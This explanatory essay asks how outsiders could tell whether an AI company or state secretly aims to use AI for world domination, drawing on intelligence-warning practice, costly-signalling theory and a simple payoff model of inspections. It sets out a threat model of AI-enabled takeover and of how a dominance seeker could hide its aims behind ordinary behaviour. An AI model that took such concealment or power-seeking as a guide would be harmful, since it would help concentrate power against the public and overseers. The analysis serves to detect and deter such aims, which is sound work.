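# Judging from outside whether an AI developer secretly seeks dominance

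## What is being asked, and by whom

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and power is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines that far outthink people, and Mateusz quotes his definition in writing for the research group Convergence Analysis. A company with most of a market does not have such an advantage, and neither does the state with the strongest army, as long as others can still refuse its demands.

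Some of the companies and states now building advanced AI might want such a lead. That aim is a dominance intention, which is different from wanting profit, prestige, safety or parity with a rival. An actor with a dominance intention would have good reason to hide it, since rivals who learned of it would try to stop the project. The people who most need to know are therefore outside observers, meaning anyone who judges a developer without authorised access to its internal deliberations. Intelligence services have long faced the same problem with foreign governments, and the American services developed a specialism in it after Pearl Harbor. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI developers, whether companies or states, American or Chinese.

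### Whether AI could confer such a lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that a lead in AI could bring dominance, under the name "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems at some point do most of the work of improving AI. Whoever has the best systems then improves them fastest, so a small lead grows. The leader next turns its systems to military use: cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, drone swarms, and factories that multiply production. Eventually the leader can easily disarm its rivals, or threaten to, and shut down every other AI programme.

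How big a lead a developer needs to become dominant depends on how fast AI improves. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) notes that leading projects in some historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in less time than that, the second project's AI may still be far inferior when the leader's reaches that point. A lead of a few months matters little if the process takes decades.

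Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, pointed out that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the tools are good enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which is conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase, which is much easier to imagine.

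Other doubts concern how long a lead would last and what it would make possible. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the technology writer Dan Wang, who observes that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Mateusz grants for argument's sake that such an AI may be possible in principle, but doubts that a state could develop it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get its way. But Mateusz is asking about domination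 with an acceptable level of moral harm, and an actor willing to do more harm would find it easier to dominate.

A developer's intentions depend more on what its leaders believe about AI than on whether they are right. Some people expect AI to transform the economy without overturning the balance of power, a view that Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. Leaders who hold this view have little reason to plan to dominate the world with AI. Leaders who accept the dominance doctrine have a motive to do so even if the doctrine is false, and they could do a lot of damage before discovering that it is.

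### Capability, wish, plan and decision

People tend to confuse four things when they talk about what a developer "is up to". A capability is what the developer can do. A wish is an outcome it would like. A plan is a worked-out way to reach that outcome, and a decision is a commitment to carry out the plan.

A laboratory that can train a system much better at cyberattack than anyone else's has that capability whether it hopes to sell security software or disarm governments. Its chief executive might dream of running the world without anyone having worked out how. A strategy team might draw up a plan, as armed forces do for wars that nobody has chosen to fight. The laboratory has decided to carry out the plan only when the people in charge commit money and staff to it.

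The everyday word "intention" can mean a wish, a plan or a decision. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of English and Chinese scholarship, makes a similar complaint about the study of states and calls for a definition of intentions that separates them from aspirations, motives, preferences, goals and grand strategy. The distinction matters because a grandiose speech is some evidence of a wish and almost none of a decision, yet people regularly treat it as evidence of both.

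Even when the terms are clear, a developer may have no settled intention to discover. On 3 October 1950, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. Chinese troops appeared in Korea about three weeks later. Cynthia Grabo, an American warning analyst, later wrote in *Strategic Warning* that she suspected military preparations explained the delay. She conceded that she could not refute those who think China had not irrevocably decided by 3 October. If they are right, even a spy with access to every file in Beijing would have found no final decision on that date.

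An intention may also be held by only some people in an organisation. Grace notes Bostrom's distinction between the group that works on a project and the group that controls it. Thousands of engineers may sincerely be building a product while the few people in control want something else. Or a faction may want dominance but keep losing the argument. In either case, "does the company want to dominate?" has no single answer, and an observer does better to ask who wants dominance and whether they could make the company pursue it.

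A developer's intentions may also change over time. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), a textbook for intelligence analysts, acknowledges that even a nation that has firmly decided on an action may change its mind. An AI developer could change in the opposite direction, adopting a plan it did not have before. Grace doubts that successful projects will choose strategically between selling their technology and hoarding it; she expects one course to look obviously better once the situation arises. If so, a developer can sincerely promise to share today and still hoard later. Proof that the promise was sincere would therefore be limited evidence of what the developer will do.

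### Open ambition and hidden ambition

Much ambition is already public. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. That term means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Companies make similar statements, and Amadori and colleagues collect examples. Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, and Alibaba's chief executive said that general intelligence is now the company's primary objective.

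As of early 2025, Mateusz found much talk from the Chinese government of leading the world in AI and using it to build economic, political and military strength, but no clear statement from the Communist Party on whether it would pursue a decisive advantage. Mateusz adds that wanting to lead is not the same as seeking world domination. The same caution applies to the American statements, because a firm that cares only about money also has a strong reason to promise its investors an unbeatable lead.

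All of this is public, but an actor might conceal a difference between its declared aim and its real one. It might say it wants to lead when it wants to dominate, or promise the advantage to an alliance of democracies, or to humanity, while intending to keep it. Such an actor is harder to spot when everyone else is open about their ambition, because it can say exactly what its competitors say.

### Secrets and mysteries

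Intelligence analysts sort questions by whether the answer exists anywhere. Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, explained the distinction to an American commission on intelligence in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996). A secret is something you can steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet missile. Stealing doesn't help with a mystery, because the people you would steal from don't know the answer either. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power a year later.

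Britain's 2004 Butler Review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, quoted in geopolitic.ro (2024), separates secrets from mysteries slightly differently. It counts an enemy's intentions as knowable but a leader's true beliefs as a mystery. The two versions agree on most cases that matter here. A plan on a company server is a secret, and so is a decision that a ruling committee has already made. What a laboratory will do with an advantage it does not yet have, and has not yet discussed, is a mystery. The versions disagree about a wish that exists only in one founder's head. It is a secret by Nye's test, since one person knows the answer. Butler's version, which would make it a mystery, seems more useful because there is no document to steal or colleague to recruit.

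Nye warned that intelligence services which concentrate on stealing secrets neglect the open sources that do most to resolve mysteries, and thought that "a lot of the answer to mysteries is in first-rate journalism". He compared stolen intelligence to a few fine pieces of a jigsaw, with the picture on the box lid coming from outside. Observers who have no spies can therefore still make some progress on a mystery. But the most anyone can offer is a conditional forecast of what these people would probably do if they found themselves far ahead.

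### Strategic and tactical warning

Warnings differ in how early they come and how much they specify. Jack Davis (2003), of the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines tactical warning as notice of a specific incident, including who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning is notice that the level or character of a danger is changing. It comes well before signs of any particular incident, so that officials can decide what to prepare for. In practice, tactical warning comes hours or days ahead. Grabo, who found no single accepted definition of strategic warning, thought of it as coming weeks or even months before a military attack. An AI programme builds slowly, so months or years is a more natural span for strategic warning about one.

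An observer can correctly judge that an attack is coming and still have no immediate warning of it. From December 1944 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East. They correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack their army in Manchuria and would be ready to do so at any time after 1 August 1945. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and by Grabo's account the army had no immediate warning.

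Grabo argued that evidence often thins out as an attack approaches, although people tend to assume it will pile up. Moving armies and supplies takes weeks and is nearly impossible to hide completely, while the last steps before an attack are staff conferences and final orders, which leave little to see. Planned dates also change. In a study she cites of 162 planned operations, about 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent early. An AI programme might well follow the same order. Chips, power supplies and buildings come first and are conspicuous. Keeping a new model for internal use, or using it to attack a rival's networks, could take only a few people and a few messages.

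Outside observers will probably be much better at strategic warning than at tactical warning. Davis thinks strategic warning is worth having even where surprise is unavoidable, and compares it to home security, where a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come can still fit better locks.

### The observers and what they can reach

A rival state has the widest reach, through agents, intercepted communications, satellites and hacking, but it can seldom publish what it learns without exposing how it learned it. A regulator can demand documents and question staff where the law allows, but only within its own jurisdiction, and its powers usually cover named subjects such as safety or competition, not a developer's ultimate aims. Journalists depend on sources and leaked documents. Independent researchers work from publications, company filings, job advertisements and the behaviour of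 released models. Regulators and researchers lose most of their access when the developer is a state project, particularly a military one.

As Grace summarises Bostrom's view, very large projects may be easy to monitor, while small ones that were secret from the outset may be hard to trace. Authorities may also miss what is happening if firms and academics resist the idea that their research is dangerous.

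Observers differ in temperament as well as access. Nye estimated that in about eight cases out of ten, the State Department's analysts were more optimistic than the CIA's, and the Defense Department's were more pessimistic. He attributed this to the people they served, since diplomats look for signs of hope and generals must prepare for the worst. A defence ministry studying a foreign laboratory will probably lean towards suspicion for the same reason, and a regulator that has to keep working with a company may lean towards trust.

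### What a mistake would cost

If the dominance doctrine is right and observers miss a real intention to dominate, they may be unable to correct the mistake later. The winner could stop every other programme and then maintain "an unassailable world order", as Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine.

A false alarm could start a war. States have sometimes launched preventive attacks because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, rather than to forestall an imminent strike. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI would provoke such an attack: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a strike would be more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A government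 might also turn to sabotage instead of war.

A false alarm can also bring about what it warns of. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mateusz cites, noticed that the American commission calling for a new Manhattan Project gave no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government meant to use general intelligence to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, still judge that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If the United States acted on the commission's advice, China would have good reason to start its own crash programme, and American analysts would then find evidence of the intention the commission had claimed.

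## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about intentions

Any developer can promise not to seek dominance, so the promise by itself is poor evidence. An outside observer needs to find something that a benign developer would do and a developer seeking dominance would not. It isn't obvious that such behaviour exists. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether it exists for states, and some think it doesn't.

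### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence, signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action meant to create an impression, and a liar can often produce it as easily as an honest actor. An index is evidence that the actor can't easily manipulate. *Robert Jervis*, a profile in a political science journal, explains that this is either because faking it would take too great a sacrifice or because it is too much a part of what the actor is.

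A chief executive's speech about sharing the benefits of AI is a signal. The amount of electricity the company's data centres use is an index, because the machines can't run without it, but it indicates the company's capability rather than its intentions.

Indices of intention are harder to find, and they depend on a theory that links the evidence to the intention. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of social unrest. An observer who believes that governments start wars to distract people from trouble at home will treat riots in a rival's capital as an index of aggression, while one who rejects that theory will ignore them. Similarly, someone might read a founder's control of a company's voting shares as an index of a wish to dominate, but founders also keep control to prevent impatient investors from selling the company.

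Scholars later renamed Jervis's signals and indices "cheap talk" and "costly signals", according to the encyclopedia entry *Jervis, Robert*. The new names shifted attention from what an actor cannot fake to what is not worth faking, which a simple model can represent.

### A restraint that only a benign developer would accept

Suppose two AI developers look identical from outside, but one is benign and the other seeks dominance. Outsiders tell each developer that they will leave it alone if it accepts some restraint, such as inspectors in its data centres, but will oppose it with export controls, lawsuits or worse if it refuses.

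Each developer accepts if being left alone is worth more to it than the restraint costs. Write T_b and T_d for what being left alone is worth to the benign developer and the dominance seeker, and C_b and C_d for what the restraint costs them. Only the benign developer accepts when

C_b < T_b and C_d > T_d.

If only a developer that does not seek dominance accepts, outsiders can tell it apart from one that does. If C_d is less than T_d, the dominance seeker also accepts. Game theorists call this pooling, and it leaves outsiders exactly as suspicious as before.

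Suppose being left alone is worth 10 to the benign developer and 30 to the dominance seeker, which gets the same commercial benefit and also a better chance of finishing its bid for dominance.

| Restraint | Cost to benign developer | Cost to dominance seeker | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge with no penalty | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Payment of 4 to a safety fund | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Payment of 12 to a safety fund | 12 | 12 | Only the dominance seeker |
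| Inspections that would stop a bid for dominance | 4 | 49 | Only the benign developer |
| The same inspections, with bad leaks of trade secrets | 15 | 60 | Neither |

The dominance seeker would lose so much from inspections because they would end its bid, which is worth 45 to it if nobody interferes. It would rather refuse them, face opposition, and keep a smaller chance of success.

The payment of 12 drives away the honest developer first, because the honest developer has less to gain from being trusted, so the bigger sacrifice is not better evidence of good faith. Once outsiders noticed who was making the payment, they would stop rewarding it and nobody would make it. A restraint is informative because the two developers give up different amounts by accepting it, and increasing the sacrifice for both doesn't help.

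Pressure can also make the test uninformative. Suppose the outsiders threaten anyone who refuses inspections with an attack that would lower either developer's payoff by a further 40. Refusing is then worth 50 to the benign developer and 70 to the dominance seeker, so both accept. The outsiders don't learn which of them wanted to dominate, but if the inspections work, they have still stopped the one that did. An observer may have to settle for constraining a developer without finding out what it wants.

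Real developers vary more than this, so their responses will rarely separate the two groups completely. If, for illustration, 90 per cent of benign developers and 30 per cent of dominance seekers would accept the inspections, a benign developer is three times as likely to accept and a dominance seeker is seven times as likely to refuse, which makes refusal the stronger evidence. But if the inspections leaked secrets, many benign developers would refuse too, and a refusal would be much weaker evidence.

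### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually because their own public will punish them. Or they can sink costs by bearing them up front, as when they mobilise troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which actors bear in the future whatever they do, and reducible costs, which they bear at the start but can partly recover by behaving as promised. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

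*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. It counts licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its examples of installment costs are lasting verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres. It counts investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost.

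CSET aimed to prevent misunderstandings. Its case studies concern military AI, democratic values in AI and the release of language models, and most of its examples would be poor tests of whether a developer seeks dominance. A developer seeking dominance needs its models to work, so it would willingly build testing facilities and study how its models reason. Chip accounting looks more useful, because it would make a hidden data centre harder to run. Outsiders may also misjudge how much a restraint burdens a developer. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so an official could easily mistake a firm's ordinary protectiveness about its code for something sinister.

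In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) test the four mechanisms on a harder case. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. In their model, which resembles the one above, failing to convince them leads to preventive war.

Sunk costs and installment costs fail in the model for the same reason the safety fund failed. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a war, since it also gets the chance to dominate. Any such cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one as well. In Fearon's case of threats, by contrast, mobilised troops are of some use to a state that means to fight but not to one that is bluffing.

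Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise would outweigh the benefits of dominance. It is hard to see what would impose such a large penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit, and other states could do little to punish a country that had already outgrown them. They do expect some penalty, because a leader might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant. Companies are also tempted to withdraw a pledge before it binds, as Google did in February 2025 with its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

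Even a large enough penalty mostly produces pooling, in which both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. Patell and Guest find separation, in which the two kinds behave differently, only in an odd case where the aggressive state is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight a war now.

They have more hope for reducible costs. The United States could place assets in escrow, recovering them if it kept its commitment and forfeiting them if it didn't. This does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish later, but the assets would have to be worth more than dominance. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it impossible to use AI against other states' survival, for instance by building systems that lack the necessary capabilities. With such a guarantee, the developer's intentions would hardly matter. But outsiders would have to check that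 the known systems had the promised limits and, what is much harder, that no unknown systems existed.

All this assumes an adversary who is sure that the advantage is coming and that the United States wants to abuse it. Patell and Guest point out that real adversaries would be unsure of both. A measure that made them somewhat less worried might prevent a war, even if it could not prove anything.

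### Why a rising developer is hard to read

The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more optimistic about reassurance. He considers two states, each unsure whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a partner, while a hostile state prefers to take advantage. To signal its intentions, the benign state looks for a concession that a hostile state would lose too much by making, but whose consequences it could itself withstand if the other side turned out to be hostile. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), Kydd's claim is that rational benign states should always be able to find such a signal.

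Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, thinks that models of this kind have made reassurance look too easy. One problem is that the balance of power changes. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because stronger states would otherwise obstruct its rise. In the early 2000s China showed little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers noticed that it would probably have behaved the same way if it had wanted to. Similarly, a laboratory a year behind its rivals will tend to favour openness and shared rules whatever it hopes to do later.

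Benign actors may also decline to send the honest signal. A state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to another. An American AI company that opened its data centres to Chinese inspectors might also lose secrets to its American competitors. Sometimes a benign actor has no need to contribute. Late nineteenth-century Britain kept world trade open and found it hard to tell whether the protectionist United States disliked that order or enjoyed it without helping to maintain it.

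Observers may also be unable to tell what a piece of behaviour is about. A hostile state will claim that its uncooperative acts concern some minor issue that the observer doesn't care about. A developer that keeps its best model to itself can cite the risk of misuse, and the claim may be true. The developer may also be protecting its profits or preparing to dominate.

Yoder concludes that reassuring an opponent is systematically harder than convincing it that one is willing to fight, though he does not say it is impossible. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change after the signal, which they call the type shift problem, and that rivals may expect these intentions to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

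### Whether great powers can read each other's intentions

In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers cannot be confident that their peers are peaceful. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, even in a democracy, and they have reasons to keep quiet or lie. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect evidence, and Rosato tries to show that each kind is unreliable.

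He first considers the type of state. Historians with open archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony. Knowing the answer would not settle much, since a state that only wants security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. Germany also fought four other liberal powers in the First World War despite their shared ideology, and he says democracies are no more peaceful than other states.

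Rosato argues that behaviour is also a poor guide to intentions. Great powers seldom cut their forces much, because doing so would leave them exposed. Delegates at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Powerful states join institutions and then ignore the rules. Past conduct would be a guide if the same leader faced the same circumstances with the same goals, but that rarely happens. Peaceful states also sometimes pretend to be aggressive to deter attack. Rosato considers all these problems minor compared with that of knowing future intentions, and he concludes that intense competition between the United States and a fully risen China is virtually inevitable.

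In *Correspondence* (2015), Charles Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to his earlier article in the same journal. Their wider work shows the disagreement most clearly. Glaser, as Yarhi-Milo quotes him, holds that a military build-up can convince an adversary that a state wants to expand for reasons other than security. If so, observers should also be able to learn something from restraint. Kydd's theory of reassurance requires some concessions to be harder for hostile states to make than for benign ones, and it allows observers to learn gradually. Haas has written about how a state's domestic institutions can signal its intentions, and Owen is best known for arguing that liberal democracies recognise one another as peaceful.

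The value of behavioural evidence depends largely on how certain an observer needs to be. Rosato is probably right that a state usually can't be confident that a rival is peaceful. But an observer who raises their estimate of the chance that a developer seeks dominance from 5 to 25 per cent has learned something worth acting on, even though they are still far from confident. Rosato's objections to individual kinds of evidence mostly show that each is inconclusive, not that it is worthless, and several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are reasonably independent.

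His argument about future intentions is harder to answer, especially for AI. No leader has ever held the kind of decisive strategic advantage that the dominance doctrine describes, so there is no past conduct in similar circumstances to learn from.

In his later book on the subject, Rosato adds historical evidence, arguing that even powers which supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States during their rapprochement or the superpowers at the end of the Cold War, remained suspicious and competed for advantage. This is weaker support than it looks, because persistent mistrust might mean either that the evidence was inconclusive or that people ignored good evidence.

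Scholars are still having a similar argument about China. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argued in *International Security* that Chinese public statements show continuity in what Beijing wants. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) collect the objections and the reply in *Correspondence*. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that counting references to "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to criticise it. Another objection is that China has taken more risks as it has grown stronger, even if its goals have stayed the same. An analyst who searched AI companies' publications for the word "dominance" would face both problems.

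### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence people actually use when they judge an adversary's intentions. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

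She compared three explanations of how observers judge intentions. The first was that they respond to behaviour that involves sacrifice or risk, such as interventions abroad and arms control treaties. The second was that they respond to changes in military strength. The third, which she expected to be right, was that they attend selectively, with leaders drawn to vivid personal impressions and intelligence services to whatever they know best how to measure. The third explanation fitted the evidence best overall.

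Leaders relied heavily on meetings to judge each other's intentions. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues judged Hitler's by his manner and his private assurances, which required no sacrifice from him. Reagan's personal impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his view of Soviet aims, alongside Gorbachev's concessions, which did involve sacrifice. Actions that carried real sacrifice or risk did change some minds. After Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the Cabinet that the real issue was "Germany's attempt to obtain world domination". By then the evidence was overwhelming, and war was less than six months away.

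Other observers did not change their minds about Soviet intentions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still thought the Soviet Union expansionist after all of Gorbachev's concessions, and Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought it merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan. *Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) argues that people interpret costly signals in light of their beliefs, and tend to embrace information that fits and dismiss what doesn't. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable. Someone who believes that a hostile state would readily fake a concession should learn less from it than someone who believes that faking it would be ruinous. But an observer is not using the evidence if no concession could reassure them or no invasion could alarm them.

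The intelligence services judged intentions by counting weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they repeatedly treated readiness as the guide to whether Germany would risk a war. Yarhi-Milo is cautious about this case because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence. American analysts judged the Soviet Union in the same way, and sometimes their reasoning was circular. They assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces, then inferred intentions from those forces.

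She did not test whether leaders or intelligence services judged better, which would have required establishing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended. Her study is therefore a reason to ask what evidence a confident judgment rests on, but not a reason to trust the people who counted weapons over those who met the adversary. A journalist who has spent an afternoon with a founder may reach the opposite conclusion from an analyst who has spent a year counting the founder's chips, without the two having considered any of the same evidence.

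### What follows for AI developers

A reassuring act by a developer is stronger evidence against a secret aim of dominance the more it would set back a developer that had that aim. Suppose a developer with a clear lead publishes the weights of its best model, the numbers that anyone with enough computers needs to run it. A developer seeking dominance would be giving away much of what it wanted, so this would be strong evidence that the leader does not currently seek dominance. The same act by a developer in fourth place would be weak evidence, since it may just be trying to win users and undercut the leader. Publishing last year's model would be weak evidence for either developer, because it would give up little by doing so.

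The reverse inference, from withholding a model to secretly seeking dominance, is much less reliable, because benign developers also have good reasons not to publish their best models, including the danger that criminals will use them. An observer who treats every refusal to publish as a sign of bad intentions would suspect nearly every developer.

A developer's behaviour under weak constraints should reveal more about its intentions than good behaviour under strong ones. Yoder notes that a declining state has probably already shown its preferences, because it had less reason to hide them at the peak of its power. Few AI developers have held that much power, but many have had smaller advantages, such as a few months with a capability nobody else had, or a customer or small country that could not go elsewhere. How they behaved then is imperfect evidence, since a developer might behave decently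 when the stakes are small but not when they are enormous. It is still better evidence than their behaviour when rivals and regulators could easily punish them.

An observer also has to distinguish a developer's restraint from its government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A company can bind itself, but it usually can't bind a government that might buy or seize its models, so foreign observers could be right to trust the company and still have learned little about the state.

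## Setting out rival explanations and choosing indicators

Most things a developer does could have an innocent explanation, so an observer who waits for one conclusive act may wait too long. To use many inconclusive observations together, intelligence services decide in advance what they would expect to see if a threat were real, then look for it. American agencies began listing such signs for the Soviet Union in about 1948, and the practice became known as indications and warning. Grabo, who specialised in it for three decades, believed her textbook was the first by an analyst to describe the method.

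### How warning analysts work

The analyst starts by stating the threat. Grabo's was fairly narrow, chiefly an attack by a hostile state's forces. The analyst then works out what the attacker would have to do beforehand. Every army must supply its troops, move them or at least alert them, and issue an order to attack. The analyst breaks these requirements down into events that somebody could notice, turning a vague item like "mobilisation" into a dozen or more specific ones. Each is an indicator, a step that the adversary would or might take. News that the adversary is taking the step is an indication.

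Grabo drew her indicators from logic and long precedent, from the opponent's military doctrine, and from its conduct in recent crises. Real crises were especially valuable. American analysts learned a great deal about how the Soviet army mobilised from its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968, and they refined their indicator lists afterwards.

Most items on a good indicator list never happen. Even a major national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of them, and collectors will see even fewer. Grabo still kept items that nobody expected to detect, because someone might detect one by luck.

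An event means little until the analyst knows how common it is. Grabo asks how often it has happened in peacetime, including in crises that did not end in war. She also thought analysts knew less about what was normal than they supposed. An agency with no current information can report every day that a country's forces are in their usual state and be right about 95 per cent of the time, because usually nothing is happening. In 1962 the Soviet Union assembled thousands of troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to send to Cuba, and no rumour of it reached the West. Western analysts noticed something only because the troops and equipment had to go by sea.

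A lack of visible activity can also be a warning sign. Armies that expect to fight call off routine training and bring their units back to base, so when a report says "not much is going on", the army may be on alert.

While watching, the analyst keeps a chronology that lists each event under the date it happened, not the date the report arrived. Events that looked unconnected may have begun in the same week, which suggests that one decision led to them. The newest report is often not the most useful one because warning, as Grabo wrote, is "cumulative, not merely current".

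Finally, the analyst reviews each piece of evidence again and asks whether it fits preparation for war, continued peace, something in between, or none of these. Grabo complained that agencies often skipped this work and came to the meeting with positions, which they discussed instead of the evidence. She also didn't trust counting the items ticked on a list, a method that in her experience had never produced a warning.

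### Capability, ambiguity and rare events

Grabo thought that intelligence at the national level should assess an enemy's intentions as well as its capabilities, contrary to an old military maxim that it should estimate only capabilities. Capabilities are often harder to measure than people think, and intentions are sometimes obvious. In the spring of 1944, German commanders looking at the Allied forces assembled in England had no reason to doubt that the Allies meant to use them. States rarely pay for an enormous build-up without expecting to use it, so Grabo thought an extraordinary build-up was often the best single indication of intent.

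She found political signs more ambiguous. Long leadership meetings or tighter policing may precede a war, but they may also have purely domestic causes. A few weeks before the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, cabled Washington that he felt a new tenseness in every Soviet official he dealt with. He was right that something was coming, but he admitted that he had no data to support the feeling, so nobody else could have checked his reasoning.

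Some military steps have almost no peacetime use. An army seldom sends interpreters and prisoner-interrogation teams to its front-line units unless it expects to take prisoners. Grabo thinks a few such rare steps should count for more than a long list of ordinary ones.

Others doubt that analysts can agree on what those steps are. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes a planning session in which American officers each proposed an unmistakable indicator of coming conflict. Every officer disputed the others' proposals, and after more than 90 minutes the argument was only getting angrier. Grabo would have partly agreed, since she thought that only direct knowledge of the decision or the order to attack was wholly reliable. But she also thought that some steps are very unlikely unless war is coming, which is enough to make them useful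 indicators even if they are not the unmistakable ones the officers wanted.

### Five explanations for the same behaviour

The threat is that an AI developer, whether a company, a state or a faction within either, secretly intends to gain dominance. An observer needs to compare this explanation with at least four others.

A developer may be seeking profit, in which case it wants customers and will share its technology at a price. It may be racing because it fears that someone else will dominate, and would accept parity if it could rely on it. It may want to lead for the sake of safety, believing that a careful laboratory at the front has time to deal with dangers and can set standards for others. Or it may not have chosen a goal yet and want to be able to choose later.

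Suppose a laboratory orders a million new chips, hires forty researchers away from a competitor and puts its model weights under heavy guard. A profit-seeker needs the chips to serve customers and the researchers to improve its product, and it guards the weights so that competitors can't get the product for free. A defensive racer fears falling behind, and fears even more that its rival will steal its work. A safety-minded leader may think it must build dangerous systems to study them, and that criminals would misuse any that leaked. A developer that is keeping its options open has to order early because data centres and power supplies take years to build. A dominance seeker would also take all three steps. Since all five explanations predict this behaviour about equally well, seeing it is no reason to prefer any of them.

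The rival explanations predict different behaviour when a developer has to give something up. A profit-seeker should sell access to its best system fairly soon, because it earns nothing from the system until it does. A defensive racer should be interested in a limit that binds its rivals equally, provided it can check that they comply. A developer that wants to lead for the sake of safety should let outsiders test its systems for danger, and should slow down if they find any. A dominance seeker has reasons to avoid all of these steps. It also has a reason to weaken the people in its own organisation who could refuse to go along, which does little for profit or safety.

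Two of these explanations describe developers that could reason their way to seeking dominance in a few steps. A defensive racer that accepts the dominance doctrine may conclude that parity cannot last and that it must dominate or be dominated. A laboratory that trusts only itself with dangerous technology may conclude that it has to shut down everyone else's projects. It would then intend to dominate, even though its concern for safety was sincere. An observer who finds good evidence of a benign motive therefore still needs to ask whether the developer would be content with a lead that others could still resist.

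Keeping options open is the rival explanation hardest to tell apart from dominance-seeking, because an actor that wants the option makes most of the same preparations. Grabo describes national decisions as a series of steps, from contingency measures through further preparations to a final order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back. An analyst who asked in May whether the Soviet Union had decided to invade was probably asking too early. A developer could likewise spend years becoming able to dominate and then decide to do so within hours.

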